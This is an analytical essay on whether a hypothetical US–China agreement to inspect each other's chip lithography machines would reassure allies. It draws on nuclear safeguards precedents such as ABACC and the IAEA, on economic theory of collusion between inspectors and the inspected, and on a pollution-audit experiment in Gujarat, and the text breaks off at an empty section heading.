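# Would US–China mutual inspection of chip-making lithography machines reassure allies and third countries?

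## The machines, the two inspectors and the countries outside the agreement

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs from which factories cut chips. The chips that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems go through such machines dozens of times, and very few companies can build the machines. If the United States and China agreed to limit their output of AI chips, lithography machines would be an obvious thing to count. Under mutual inspection, each country's inspectors would visit the other's chip factories, or fabs.

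Other countries would have a large stake in the result but no inspectors in the United States or China. The Netherlands and Japan build nearly all the machines, and Taiwan and South Korea hold most of the most advanced ones. Each of these countries would have to decide whether to believe what the two powers reported or press for verification by a body that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

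### How lithography limits the supply of AI chips

Inside the machine, light passes through or bounces off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and optics shrink the image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The fab etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and starts on the next layer. A short formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

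half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process. The physical lower limit for k₁ is 0.25, and good fabs work at around 0.3.

The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer that raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, the smallest features they can print are about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which reduces this to about 12 nanometres with the usual NA of 0.33, and about 7 with the newest model's NA of 0.55. The shorter wavelength also makes EUV machines very hard to build. A laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten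 tin every second to make the light, and because air and glass absorb it, the whole light path runs through a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

DUV machines can print finer than 43 nanometres if the fab splits one layer over several exposures. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method to make "7-nanometre" chips (now a trade name for a generation rather than a measurement), including AI processors for Huawei. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the fab gets fewer good chips. An agreement that counted only EUV machines would probably count none in China's fabs and would miss the DUV machines that make China's AI chips today.

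A single EUV machine could serve roughly 48,000 wafers a year, enough for nearly three million large AI processors before defects. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines, rates a recent model at about 220 wafers an hour. The estimate assumes that the machine averages half that rate over a year, that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and that a wafer has room for 60 processors. A fab also needs hundreds of other tools to turn exposures into chips, but inspectors who overlooked three or four EUV machines would still be missing a serious AI programme.

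### Who makes the machines and who holds them

ASML's results for 2025 show sales of 48 EUV machines, up from 44 in 2024. Its yearly figures since 2017 add up to roughly 300. DUV machines are far more numerous. ASML sold 374 in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Nikon, its only established rival in immersion, sells far fewer, and Canon sells around 200 machines a year for coarser layers.

| Place | Lithography machines it makes | Advanced fabs on its territory |
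|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML: all commercial EUV, most immersion DUV | None at the leading edge |
| Japan | Nikon: DUV, including immersion; Canon: DUV for coarser layers | Micron in Hiroshima and Rapidus in Hokkaido, both with EUV |
| Taiwan | None | TSMC, the largest user of EUV |
| South Korea | None | Samsung and SK Hynix, both with EUV |
| United States | Major components, such as light sources, but no complete machines of this class | Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant, both with EUV |
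| China | Older DUV types; newer ones in development | SMIC and others, with DUV only |

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018, as Reuters reported in January 2020, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence the next year. Chinese fabs bought DUV machines instead, and China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales by value in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. China probably now has a few hundred immersion machines, but there is no public register to confirm the number.

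The American inspectors would inspect DUV machines, while the Chinese inspectors would see EUV machines that China cannot buy, some of them in a Taiwanese company's fab in Arizona. Most of the world's EUV machines would be in Taiwan and South Korea, where neither side's inspectors would go.

### China's own machines

China's established lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, sells machines for making older generations of chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng. EUV machines are much harder to build, and public knowledge of China's effort comes mostly from a Reuters investigation published in December 2025. It reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory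 floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was precision optics.

Reuters reported that some of the recruits worked under false names, with matching identity cards. This matters more for inspection than the dates do, because a state that hides its engineers' names could also leave the building out of a declaration.

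Outsiders would also lose a check they have today if China built its own machines. Nearly every advanced machine now in China was made in the Netherlands or Japan, and its maker has its serial number, delivery address and usually its service history. No foreign company would have these records for a Chinese-built machine, so inspection would get harder as China's own industry improved, whatever the inspectors did.

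### The agreement in one concrete version

The agreement is hypothetical. Researchers have published schemes for verifying limits on AI, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed inspecting the other's lithography machines. The discussion below uses one simple version of the agreement, so that each argument is about the same treaty.

The agreement covers EUV machines and immersion DUV machines on the territory of the two parties. Each side promises to hold no more than an agreed number and to declare every machine, giving its model, serial number, location and condition (running, in storage, under repair or scrapped). Inspectors from the other side visit the listed locations, called declared sites, count the machines and match each to its entry. Each side gives notice before it moves a machine. If an inspector finds an empty bay or an extra machine, or suspects an undeclared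 site, the matter goes to a joint commission of American and Chinese officials who meet in private. The bilateral finding is what the two sides then report about compliance, jointly or separately.

Lithography machines are easier to count than chips because they are much harder to hide. A chip fits in a pocket, and years of export controls have not stopped chip smuggling. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). An EUV machine weighs well over a hundred tonnes and needs a specially prepared building. Immersion DUV machines are smaller, more numerous and sold second-hand, so they would be easier to lose track of.

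### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The two governments are talking about AI, but not about anything as intrusive as mutual inspection. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to a bulletin from China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

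Even the incident channel needs a lot of groundwork. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the American state broadcaster VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were worth a call. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

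On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

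That understanding shows, on a small scale, the problem third countries would face. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. A government in Tokyo or Seoul trying to learn what Trump and Xi had settled would be comparing a television interview with a state media summary.

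The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

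The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so if it led to an inspection agreement, the two governments would discuss any awkward discovery in a fab alongside tariffs and farm purchases. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he seems unlikely to allow international inspectors into fabs in Arizona. He might accept Chinese inspectors more readily, if he accepted any, which is one reason to ask how far a purely bilateral agreement could go.

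### The nuclear precedents

Governments have faced a version of this problem before, with nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its traditional agreements focus mainly on the material a state declares. Since 1997 it has also offered states an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared nuclear activity.

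ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, is the closest precedent for US–China mutual inspection. Argentina and Brazil set it up in 1991, after years of worrying about each other's nuclear programmes, and it sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects in both countries and must reach an independent conclusion from its own evidence, even when the two agencies share an inspection.

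A 1957 treaty created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material across the member states, so French plants are inspected by a European body rather than by a single neighbouring country. The IAEA also verifies Euratom's findings.

In both cases, neighbours built their own working inspectorate, but the rest of the world still wanted an outside party to inspect. Lithography has no equivalent of the IAEA, and nobody has a standing mandate to enter fabs and count machines on behalf of countries outside the agreement, so someone would have to create one.

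### What an outsider would ask

"Reassure" is a loose word. An official in Taipei or The Hague who receives a bilateral finding that all is well could be satisfied on one point and alarmed on another. Four questions cover most of what the official would want to know:

1. Would the inspectors find a breach?
2. Would they tell us?
3. Does the agreement cover what threatens us?
4. Would anything follow?

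Finding a breach depends partly on technique. Counting large machines at declared sites is fairly easy, and two suspicious rivals may do it very thoroughly. Finding machines at undeclared sites is harder. American inspectors could match every serial number on China's list and still not know about a hall in Shenzhen that was missing from it. To find it, they would need intelligence, a right to visit suspected sites, or records from the companies that make the machines and parts.

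Whether the inspectors would tell other countries about a breach depends on what their government stood to lose. Suppose American inspectors count two fewer machines than China listed, in the week before a trade truce expires. Washington might announce the shortfall, or it might take the matter to the joint commission, accept a promise to correct the list, and certify compliance. The second response would be a lenient finding, meaning a report of compliance by inspectors who knew of a breach or chose not to pursue it. To a third country, the certificate would look the same as an honest one.

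Even perfect inspectors who disclosed everything they knew could not make up for gaps in what the agreement covers. The United States and China would write it around what they fear from each other. Taiwan, for example, might worry more about the chips in Chinese missiles, many of which a fab can make on older DUV machines that the agreement would not cover.

The joint commission in this version can discuss a breach but cannot punish one. The United States could withdraw, tighten its export controls, or do nothing. Some third countries could also act, since the Netherlands and Japan control exports of their own machines and spare parts. They guard that power from Washington as well as from Beijing. On a recent visit to Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister called export controls a decision for his own country and opposed an American bill to tighten sales of chip-making equipment to China, according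 to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A government that intends to use this power needs evidence it can defend to its own parliament and companies, and the word of one of the two inspectors may not be enough.

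## When rivals have reason to expose each other, and when to keep quiet

If a US or Chinese inspector notices a breach in a fab, the inspector's government decides whether to disclose it. An official in Tokyo or The Hague sees only the resulting report and has to decide how much of it to believe. A clean report could mean that nobody cheated, that the inspectors missed the cheating, or that they caught it and their government kept quiet.

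Rivalry between the United States and China gives both governments a strong reason to inspect well, but a weaker and less steady reason to tell anyone else what they find.

### Why a rival inspects carefully

The best argument for trusting rivals to inspect each other is that each is harmed if the other cheats. If China secretly kept 50 immersion machines outside the agreement, the United States would be limiting its own AI industry while China broke its promise, so American inspectors would search thoroughly. If they found an empty bay in a Shanghai plant, they would want to see the repair order and then the machine, whereas a neutral inspector might accept the plant manager's word that it was out for repair. Both governments can also draw on chip engineers, satellites and intelligence agencies that few third countries could match.

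Each side would often gain from exposing a breach by the other, too. Washington has spent years asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales to China, and proof of a Chinese breach would be its best argument for those restrictions. Beijing could use an American breach to argue that export controls exist to protect an American lead. Officials in either capital who had opposed the agreement would want the breach made public, and in Washington they could take it to Congress or the press. Chinese officials have no comparable outlet, so Beijing could more easily keep quiet about a breach by the other side.

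All this makes the inspectors unlikely to be lazy or friendly. But a government can want to know about a breach without wanting others to know. Once Washington has the facts, it can adjust its own plans, complain in the joint commission, or ask for something in return for overlooking the breach. It can do all of this without involving a third country, and the last option works only while the breach is secret.

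### Reasons to say nothing

The most obvious reason for a government to keep quiet about a breach is to protect a wider bargain. Because the AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, a government that exposed a breach could lose a deal it wanted more. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite new American chip restrictions, and a discrepancy in a machine count might look small next to those.

Under mutual inspection, unlike one-way inspection, each government may keep quiet about the other's breaches to prevent its own from being exposed. Suppose American inspectors in Shanghai find two machines missing, while Chinese inspectors in Arizona find one whose serial number is not on the American list. Either government could go public, but it would expect the other to do the same the next day. Both could instead correct their lists and say nothing. They could agree to this without any payment, and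 a joint commission that meets in private would be a convenient place to do it.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but fear exposing the sources and methods behind it. For example, American intelligence might learn of an undeclared hall in Shenzhen from an engineer who works there. If Washington named the hall, Chinese counter-intelligence would look for whoever knew the address. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson) extends the argument to commercial information, which inspectors would constantly encounter in a fab. A full account of what Chinese inspectors saw at TSMC's Arizona plant could reveal how the company makes its chips.

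The two political scientists' proposed remedy is an international organisation that can receive sensitive evidence, act on it and keep it secret. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to verification, but warns that sharing it creates risks for both the agencies that provide it and the organisations that receive it. The problem would be worst at undeclared sites, because an inspector who counts machines at a declared site has no secret source to protect.

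The remaining worry is that China might retaliate if Washington exposed a breach. It could restrict rare earth exports, as it did during the 2025 trade dispute, or send the American inspectors home, and Washington would then lose its own view into Chinese fabs. A government that has found one breach may prefer to keep quiet so that its inspectors can stay and watch for the next.

### The nuclear programmes that Washington kept secret

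Nuclear history offers some evidence of how often governments act on these motives, because the United States has declassified many of the papers in which officials debated what to reveal. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) used these papers to study 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons programmes. They found that in five of the 13, Washington hid what it knew about another country's programme.

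Their explanation rests on a formal model with three states. One breaks a rule, an enforcer with good intelligence sees the violation and chooses whether to reveal it, and an onlooker decides whether to keep obeying the rule. Exposure helps if it brings enough pressure to make the violator stop. If the violator carries on, exposure may lead the onlooker to arm in self-defence, or to conclude that many states cheat and that breaking the rule has few consequences. The enforcer therefore hides a violation when it cannot reverse it and expects exposure to lead others to break the rule too. Otherwise, revealing the violation is better for the enforcer.

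The 13 cases fit this pattern:

| | Washington thought it could reverse the programme | Washington thought it could not |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that others would follow | Revealed: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| Lower risk | Revealed: Libya, Algeria | Revealed: Brazil, Argentina |

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to limit nuclear weapons to five states. Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as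 possession itself", and in September Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, agreed to keep the programme quiet. The *New York Times* reported the American assessment the following July. By then many governments suspected that Israel had the weapon, but Washington still preferred to leave it unconfirmed.

Washington had more power over South Korea. After detecting a nuclear weapons programme there in 1975, it threatened to withhold loans, military aid and nuclear cooperation. Because South Korea was an ally, American officials avoided criticising it publicly. They spoke privately to the countries that might sell it nuclear equipment and leaked the story to newspapers. Seoul suspended the programme in December 1976. Carnegie and Carson count this as publicity, even though American officials chose which governments to tell directly. In a lithography dispute, Washington would probably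 tell The Hague and Tokyo first, because they could cut off parts and service, while governments with less to withhold might learn about the breach from a newspaper.

Carnegie and Carson argue that Washington was not simply protecting its friends when it kept quiet, because India and Iraq were not allies, and it revealed the programme of South Korea, which was. They concede that other motives would have been enough to explain the silence about Pakistan. Thirteen cases cannot rule out every competing explanation, but they show that a capable government with a real interest in a rule sometimes hides violations of it.

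Unlike Israel's bomb, a large hidden stock of Chinese lithography machines would threaten the United States. Washington would find it hard to ignore hundreds of extra machines and would probably want allies to help it respond. Rivalry would do much less to prevent silence about a small breach, or one discovered at an awkward time.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is breaking the agreement. Suppose also that American inspectors detect 80 per cent of breaches, and that their government conceals a detected breach with probability c. If China is complying, the report is always clean.

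In 100 hypothetical repeats of this situation, China complies 80 times and cheats 20 times, and the inspectors catch 16 of the 20 breaches. If Washington publishes all 16, an official in The Hague sees 84 clean reports. Four of them are wrong because the inspectors missed a breach, so the chance that any one clean report is wrong is 4.8 per cent. If Washington conceals half of the 16, there are 92 clean reports and 12 are wrong, or 13 per cent. If it conceals all 16, all 100 reports are clean and 20 are wrong. The official learns nothing from them, because the chance of a breach is still 20 per cent, as it was before the inspections.

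The general formula, with p for the initial chance of a breach and d for the share that inspectors detect, is:

chance of a breach after a clean report = p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r), where r = d × (1 − c)

The quantity r is the chance that a breach ends up in a public report. Detection and disclosure enter only through their product, so good inspectors cannot make up for a secretive government:

| Share of breaches that inspectors detect | Nothing concealed (c = 0) | Half concealed (c = 0.5) | Everything concealed (c = 1) |
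|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 13% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 11% | 20% |

If inspectors find every breach but their government hides half of what they find, an outsider learns of only half the breaches, just as it would if the inspectors missed half and their government published the rest. Spending on better seals and cameras would therefore help Washington and Beijing more than it would help Seoul.

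The model greatly simplifies the real situation by treating c as fixed, although a government would be more likely to conceal a breach just before a summit than during a quarrel. The outsider also does not know c, which matters a great deal when reports accumulate. Suppose inspectors return every year for five years and any breach lasts throughout. If Washington tossed a coin each year to decide whether to publish any breach it found, five clean reports would lower the chance of a breach to about 2 per cent. But a government that has decided to keep quiet will probably continue to do so. If the outsider thinks it equally likely that Washington always publishes and that it never does, the first clean report lowers the chance to 13 per cent, and four more lower it only to 11 per cent.

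The 20 per cent starting chance of a breach also depends on what Chinese officials expect Washington to do. If they expect it to hide their breaches, they have less to lose by cheating, so a breach becomes more likely before any inspection, though they must still consider how Washington might respond in private. The model also treats two missing machines and 200 as the same breach, and it ignores evidence that an outsider already has, such as a manufacturer's service records. Because only one side inspects in the model, it cannot represent a deal in which each government hides the other's breaches.

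### When the accusation is false

The example also assumes that nobody accuses a country that is complying. Carnegie and Carson make the same assumption in their model, reasoning that an enforcer has to show evidence. But a government could easily make a false accusation by mistake, for instance if a machine was away from the fab for repair or a clerk had miscopied a serial number. It might also exaggerate on purpose, to get out of an agreement it no longer liked or to persuade allies to tighten their export controls.

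Suppose Washington wrongly accuses China in 5 per cent of the cases where China complies. It then makes four false accusations in the 80 such cases. If Washington also publishes every real breach it finds, 16 of its 20 accusations are true, or 80 per cent. If it conceals half of those breaches, only eight of its 12 accusations are true, or 67 per cent. Concealing breaches therefore makes both its accusations and its clean reports less believable.

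The best-known modern example is Iraq. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was still trying to build nuclear ones. The IAEA then had inspectors in Iraq, and in March its head reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase were not authentic. The United States invaded anyway and found no stockpiles. The IAEA did not prevent the war, but its findings gave governments that stayed out of it evidence to cite besides their own doubts.

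An official in The Hague should consider the state of US–China relations when judging an inspection finding. When the two governments are hostile, Washington has little reason to cover for Beijing, so a clean report deserves more trust and an accusation deserves less. During a thaw, the official should be more wary of a clean report. A false accusation would hurt the Dutch government directly if the government made ASML stop servicing machines in China and the machine reported missing then turned up in a repair shop.

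### Bribing the inspector, in theory

Economists have a well-developed theory of inspectors who make deals with the people they inspect. It starts with Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the next year. Tirole described an organisation in which an agent works for a principal, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how the agent is doing, which he can hide but not forge. If the proof would cost the agent 100 dollars, the agent will pay up to 100 dollars to suppress it. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal has to offer him more than that for reporting. Tirole concluded that such deals can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and the flow of information through the organisation.

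Harsher penalties for cheating can make collusion harder to prevent. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) studied shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. A heavier penalty raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer the auditor, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. The same could happen between states. If the agreement obliged Washington to respond to any breach with severe sanctions, Beijing would offer more for Washington's silence, and Washington would have its own reasons to avoid triggering the sanctions. A third country that lobbied for tougher penalties might therefore get more lenient findings.

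Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. Critics have at times suspected both ABACC and Euratom of the leniency that the theory associates with internal auditors, and the IAEA acts as the external auditor in both cases. However, Kofman and Lawarree assume that external auditors are honest, while a real outside body would have to earn a reputation for honesty.

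Collusion can also begin before an inspection has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what the inspection found from one who accepts payment to stop looking. It shows that the supervisor's principal can ignore the second type when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Counting machines at declared sites roughly meets those conditions, but searching for undeclared machines is slow and uncertain. An American government that wanted to avoid a dispute that year could ask for fewer visits to suspected sites, and it would then have no discovery to lie about.

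The theory fits states imperfectly, because Taiwan and the Netherlands cannot set American inspectors' pay or dismiss them the way a company's shareholders can rewrite an auditor's contract. The closest they can come to rewarding disclosure is to offer cooperation. For instance, the Dutch government could say that it would consider restricting spare parts if Washington shared proof of a breach. That would give Washington more reason to disclose a breach, but it would also make a false accusation more tempting.

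### Rivals who restrain everyone else

Great powers can collude to restrain other countries, not only to let each other cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, after both had seen proliferation disrupt their own alliances. In this account, the superpowers formed a kind of cartel that coerced a few resistant states, which was feasible because most countries complied voluntarily under a broader bargain. Coe and Vaynman draw on the history of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the system substantially reduced proliferation.

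The superpowers also had ways to recruit reluctant countries. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models proliferation as many local rivalries and shows how the superpowers could combine threats and bribes to deal with them. He argues that such private deals can help build a treaty open to many countries.

This history is both encouraging and worrying for third countries. It shows that bitter rivals can enforce a rule together when both want it, but the rule restrained other countries, including the superpowers' own allies. If the United States and China capped their own production of AI chips, neither would want the work to move to South Korea or Japan. The two might then press Seoul and Tokyo to accept limits they had no part in writing. A South Korean official could trust every finding from the US–China inspections and still see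 the partnership as a threat.

The shared interest may also not last. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation on which nuclear non-proliferation has historically rested. Coe and Vaynman's evidence concerns how superpowers treated other states, so the record of arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow is a better guide to how the two handled each other's breaches.

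### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can randomly assign factories, though not states, to honest and dishonest inspection regimes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Plants chose and paid their auditors, and could hire someone else next time. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, often less than the cost of taking the readings properly.

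The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed the rules for the others over two years:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Pay:** the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- **Re-checking:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
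- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under the old system to see how bad it was. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

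The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

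The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also caution that two years is a short time and that the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### What carries over to states

The experiment supports part of the case for using rivals as inspectors. Gujarat's auditors lied because they depended on the plants for their next job. China would not choose or pay the American inspectors, and a reputation for leniency would not help their careers in Washington. Mutual inspection between rivals therefore avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits, without random assignment or a central fund.

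A conflict of interest would remain higher up. In the experiment, the auditors reported to a regulator that was prepared to punish the worst offenders. American inspectors would report to a government that was also negotiating over tariffs and had fabs of its own under Chinese inspection. A bonus for accuracy could make the inspectors' counts more reliable, but a president could still decide not to publish them. The fall in pollution also depended on penalties, such as cutting off electricity, and no higher authority could impose such penalties on the United States or China.

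Third countries would most like to copy the re-checking in the Gujarat reform, but it is also the part they are least able to arrange themselves. The engineering colleges could take the same readings at the same plants because the regulator backed them. Repeating even a fifth of the American counts in Shanghai would require people whom China had given the right to enter the fab.

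## How the IAEA checks Argentina and Brazil's mutual inspections

Argentina and Brazil have given an outside body, the IAEA, the right to repeat their inspectors' measurements. The two countries, their joint agency ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in December 1991. It took effect on 4 March 1994, and the IAEA publishes it as INFCIRC/435.

The arrangement gives other countries good reason to believe what Argentina and Brazil declare, but much less reason to believe that the two have declared everything. Foreign governments also see very little of the evidence.

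### Why the two countries let the IAEA in

Argentina and Brazil had competed for prestige for generations, and in the 1970s their military governments were speeding up nuclear programmes that worried Washington. Their engineers got on better than their generals did, and *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces the first cautious technical cooperation to 1974, five years before the two countries settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná river. After civilian presidents took over, in 1983 in Argentina and 1985 in Brazil, each country opened its most sensitive plant to the other. A history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, lists a Brazilian visit to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and an Argentine visit to Brazil's plant at Aramar in 1988. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction,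 and the same plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

These visits reassured Argentina and Brazil more than anyone else. In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug at Cachimbo, apparently for a nuclear test. Neither country had joined the NPT, which both considered unfair, and the IAEA safeguards they had already accepted mostly covered imported plants and material, not the enrichment plants they had built themselves.

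Foreign suppliers were also raising their demands. West Germany, which had sold reactors to both countries, announced in 1990 that it would sign new nuclear contracts only with customers that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member countries agree on common export rules, adopted the same condition, which ABACC's inspections alone would not have met.

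The Quadripartite Agreement let Argentina and Brazil satisfy the suppliers without joining the NPT, and it was easier to defend at home than a foreign inspection regime. According to the preamble of the *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991), the two countries asked for IAEA safeguards voluntarily and made their own accounting system the basis of the agreement. The agreement also suspended the older ones covering individual plants.

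Neighbours and suppliers responded well. Chile and Argentina both brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, into force in January 1994, and Brazil did so in May. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group that year and Brazil followed in 1996. By 1998 both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had earlier refused to join.

Two of ABACC's directors, Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina and Orpet Peixoto of Brazil, told Dunlap in 2014 that this history was unusual. Fernández said that trust had grown first among engineers and later reached the presidents, and she doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere. Peixoto was more hopeful, but he pointed out that the two countries had spent years making their accounting systems compatible before they created an agency. The United States and China would be building trust in the opposite order,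 starting with their presidents.

### How ABACC works

ABACC is small. Dunlap describes a secretariat of about a dozen people in Rio de Janeiro and a budget of roughly $5 million a year, which the two governments fund equally. A commission of two officials from each country supervises ABACC. The inspectors are mostly engineers and safeguards specialists who keep their regular jobs at home and work for ABACC only during a mission.

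The inspectors audit documents, count items, measure radiation, check seals and cameras, and take samples. In 2020 they carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, across 77 sites. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so a sample from a Brazilian plant may go to an Argentine laboratory.

The Quadripartite Agreement sets out how the resulting information reaches the IAEA:

1. The plant's operator records every change in its stock of nuclear material and keeps the records for at least five years.
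2. The national government sends ABACC reports based on those records.
3. ABACC checks the reports and keeps central accounts for both countries.
4. Every month ABACC sends the IAEA a list of the changes. After each stocktaking it also sends a full balance, normally within 30 days.
5. ABACC gives the IAEA its reports on all the inspections it performs under the agreement, as Article 16 of the attached Protocol requires.

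The accounts cover one material balance area at a time, meaning a plant or part of a plant where inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The arithmetic is the same as in a warehouse:

book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments

material unaccounted for = book inventory − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. Its books should show 1,020 kilograms. If inspectors measure 1,018, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference could come from theft, uranium stuck in the pipes or an imprecise scale, and inspectors can't tell which if their measurements are accurate only to within five kilograms. The IAEA therefore states its technical conclusion for each area as an amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. Lithography machines would be simpler to account for, because inspectors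 could count whole machines.

### How the IAEA reaches its own conclusion

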